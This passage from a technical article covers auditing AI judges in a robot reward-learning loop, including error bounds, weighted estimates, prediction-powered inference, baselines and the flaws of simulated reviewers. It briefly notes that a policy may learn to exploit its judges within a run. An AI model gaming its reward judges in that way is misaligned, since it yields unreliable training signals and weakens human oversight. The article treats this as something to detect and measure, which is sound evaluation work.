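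$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation on the right works for samples above about 30.

| Audits without an error | Runs at four audits each | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 53% |
| 20 | 5 | 14% |
| 60 | 15 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 75 | 1.0% |

In Kohli's panel of nine judges, 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong. At that rate, an audit of four unanimous verdicts would find no errors 68% of the time, while an audit of 60 would find none only 0.3% of the time.

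Medical researchers use the same approximation for side effects that nobody observed in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them also to ask how thoroughly the investigators checked for side effects. Audits can miss errors too, because video may not reveal excessive force and people overlook even visible errors. If two reviewers each catch 90% of the judges' errors and an error counts only when both catch it, the bound after 60 clean audits rises from 4.9% to about 6%.

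The bound also assumes that the 15 runs are comparable, with the same judges, the same kind of task and similar policies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much a judge's accuracy can depend on whose work it is judging. The paper scores a judge by the share of right answers it approves minus the share of wrong answers it approves. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. In one test, a correction that assumed the judge's error rates were the same for both models confidently ranked the worse model higher.

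Errors may also build up within a run as the policy learns to exploit the judges. With one audit per round, only 15 of the 60 audits come from final rounds, and even if all 15 are clean, the upper bound on the error rate in those rounds is still 18%. A designer who mainly cares about the final policy should move some audits from early rounds to late ones.

If a change to the rule only makes the loop escalate more cases, the designer can keep counting the old audits of cases that it still wouldn't escalate, because those audits remain a random sample of such cases. A new judge or a very different policy requires new audits.

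### Combining triggered answers with audits

Human answers collected only when the rule triggers tend to overstate the judges' error rate. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) avoids this bias by giving every case some chance of a human label, with higher chances for uncertain cases, and weighting each answer by the inverse of that chance. In tests on survey, census and protein data, the method sometimes needed over 80% fewer labels than random sampling that didn't use a model's predictions.

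Suppose 15 runs of the tray loop produce 600 comparisons. The loop escalates 100 of them, and people find that the judges were wrong on 40. People also audit 60 of the other 500 and find three errors. Each audited case represents 500/60 = 8.3 cases, so the three errors represent about 25. The estimated error rate is (40 + 25)/600 = 11%. Pooling the 160 answers without weighting would give 43/160 = 27%.

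Weighting cannot correct for cases that had no chance of selection. Zrnic and Candès also warn that a very small chance makes the estimate unstable, because one answer then represents many cases. They therefore mix their uncertainty-based rule with uniform random sampling, which has the same purpose as the audit sample here.

### Correcting a judge's average score

A small human sample can also correct a judge's average score. Suppose the designer wants to know how often the final robot delivers the tray acceptably, and the judge approves 80% of 1,000 recordings. A person labels 50 of them, chosen at random. The judge approves 84% of those 50 and the person approves 70%, so the judge's score is 14 points too high on the sample. Subtracting 14 points from 80% gives an estimate of 66%.

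This method is called prediction-powered inference. For $N$ recordings with only a judge's score $\tilde s$ and $n$ with both that score and a person's score $s$, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - \tilde s_j\right)$$

If the human sample is random, the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, and nobody needs to know what the judge's bias is. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulates a developer trying to make an AI system's written feedback plainer. The judge favours long answers and the new version writes shorter ones, so its scores show no difference between the two versions. After correction with 15 human-labelled items per version, the new version is ahead by 1.43 points out of 25, close to the true gain of 1.5. The judge's agreement with people was high (0.83 on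 a scale where 1 is perfect), so checking agreement alone would not have exposed the problem.

How much human labelling can a judge replace? Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that even with unlimited judge scores, $n$ human labels can be worth at most

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. They also prove that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated system succeeds. In that case, the judge can at most double the value of the human labels. The result covers binary scores, human labels drawn at random and any unbiased method that uses only the scores.

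Suppose the tray robot succeeds 90% of the time and the judge agrees with people 85% of the time. Even if the judge catches every failure, it must wrongly reject 15% of all deliveries, so most of its rejections are mistakes. The squared correlation is then $\rho^2 = 0.33$, and 50 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts are as informative as 75 human labels alone.

The limit doesn't apply when the judge is better at judging than the system is at the task. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the maximum gain rises from two to four times the labels. Judging a task can be much easier than doing it, as when a program checks whether the cups are upright. But in tests on two language-model benchmarks with binary scores, Dorner and colleagues found gains above twofold only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

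The limit often won't apply to a comparison between a new policy and the previous one either, because the new policy may win only about half the time while the judge agrees with people more often than that. The gain can still be small. In the racing experiment, the judge agreed with people 74% of the time. If its errors were equally common in both directions and each policy won half the comparisons, $\rho^2$ would be 0.23 and each human label would be worth 1.3 labels without the judge. For each label to be worth two, the judge would have to agree with people 85% of the time.

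Agreement can be high even when the judge's scores are useless. If the robot succeeds 95% of the time and the judge approves a random 95% of deliveries, the judge's verdicts match the actual outcomes 90.5% of the time. The judge's approval rate equals the robot's success rate, but its scores contain no information about which deliveries failed.

With few labels, the correction can make the estimate less accurate than the plain human average. A common version gives the judge's scores less weight when they seem unreliable, but it must estimate that weight from the same small sample. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed scores, this version beats the plain human average only if the correlation between judge and human scores is above $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. That threshold is 0.71 with four labels and 0.13 with 60. Audit scores are usually binary, so these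 figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the four audits from one run are too few for the correction to help.

Arawjo recommends at least 15 human labels for each version under comparison, and preferably 30. He considers a judge worthwhile when $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4 and not worth using below 0.2. The labels must not include any that the developer used to improve the judge, because the judge will look more accurate on those than it is. So if the tray loop's designer rewrites the judge's prompt after seeing the audit in round 3, that audit's labels can't be used to correct the new judge's scores.

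### Baselines the rule has to beat

Audits measure the errors that remain, but they don't show whether the triggers were worth building. For that, the designer has to compare the rule with simpler ones that use the same number of human judgements:

| Baseline | In the tray loop | What beating it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Random asking | Eight comparisons at random | The triggers choose useful cases |
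| Fixed intervals | Two questions after every round, about the top candidates | The rule picks better times to ask |
| Fewest labels first | Questions about the kind of comparison with the fewest human labels | The uncertainty estimates are better than counting |

These baselines are harder to beat than they look. Random questions did as well as SPARQ's progress trigger, Oh and colleagues found almost no benefit from active selection, and asking about the pairs with the fewest labels nearly matched Lail's best rule. But selection has clearly helped in other cases. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), a model trained on 256,000 selected examples consistently outperformed one trained on the same number of randomly chosen ones.

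A rule that does best on one task may not do best on another. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared eight selection rules, including random choice, using labels from real crowdworkers. The workers' average accuracy ranged from 56% to 79% across the three text collections, and they sometimes declined to answer. No rule was consistently best. One that tried to match each text with the best worker was among the top three on news articles but came last on film plots. Accuracy on the news articles barely rose as labels accumulated, so a baseline that never asks is also worth including.

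The comparison should use a measure that none of the rules had access to, such as a separate human evaluation of the final robots. It also needs many runs. If random asking produces an acceptable robot in half of its runs and the new rule does so in 80%, the designer needs about 39 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller first test is to have people label all 40 comparisons in a few runs and then work out which ones each rule would have asked about. This shows which rule finds more of the judges' errors, but not how the answers would have changed later rounds.

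### How simulated people can flatter a rule

Simulated people let a designer test a rule over hundreds of runs. The simplest kind answers according to the true reward, which is also used to score the result, so it never misunderstands the task. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning rewards from preferences, makes the test harder by adding mistakes to the answers. But *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022) points out that these mistakes are not based on data from people or on research into cognitive biases.

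Simulations also tend to treat every case as equally easy for a person, which favours rules that seek out difficult cases. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) notes that cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. Suppose a simulated person is right 90% of the time on every pair, while a real one is right only 70% of the time on the pairs that set off triggers. When the judges have a 75% chance of being right, the tray loop's formula gives a question a value of 20 × (0.90 − 0.75) − 1 = 2. With the real person's accuracy, the value is 20 × (0.70 − 0.75) − 1 = −2, so the loop would do better not to ask.

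Stored answers can have a similar effect. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a rule for choosing which pairs to compare, using a judge that always gave the same verdict on the same pair. The rule beat strong alternatives, but its lead disappeared when the judge could change its verdict when asked again about the same pair. It still beat the simple method of asking about each pair in turn. The tests of RLTHF also used stored answers.

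A language model playing the person is more flexible but often too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how 451 people and 31 simulated users dealt with the same customer-service agent. The simulated users cooperated more, complained less and gave higher ratings. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the simulated user changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Neither study tested reward judgements, but a simulated reviewer that approves too readily would make a rule that seldom asks look safer than it is.

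Real human feedback sometimes works nearly as well as simulated feedback. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), real answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. On one task, though, real people did better, apparently because they were told to prefer a robot that stood upright, which helped it learn. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) also found only a small loss in performance with real ratings, even though people often gave different ratings to behaviours with similar true rewards.

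Simulation is therefore an easy way to find bugs and discard rules that fail even with an ideal reviewer. For each rule that passes, the designer should measure how accurately real people judge the cases it selects, then use those figures in the simulation instead of assuming the same accuracy for every case. The final comparison with the baselines still needs people to answer live, so that their mistakes affect what the loop trains on next.
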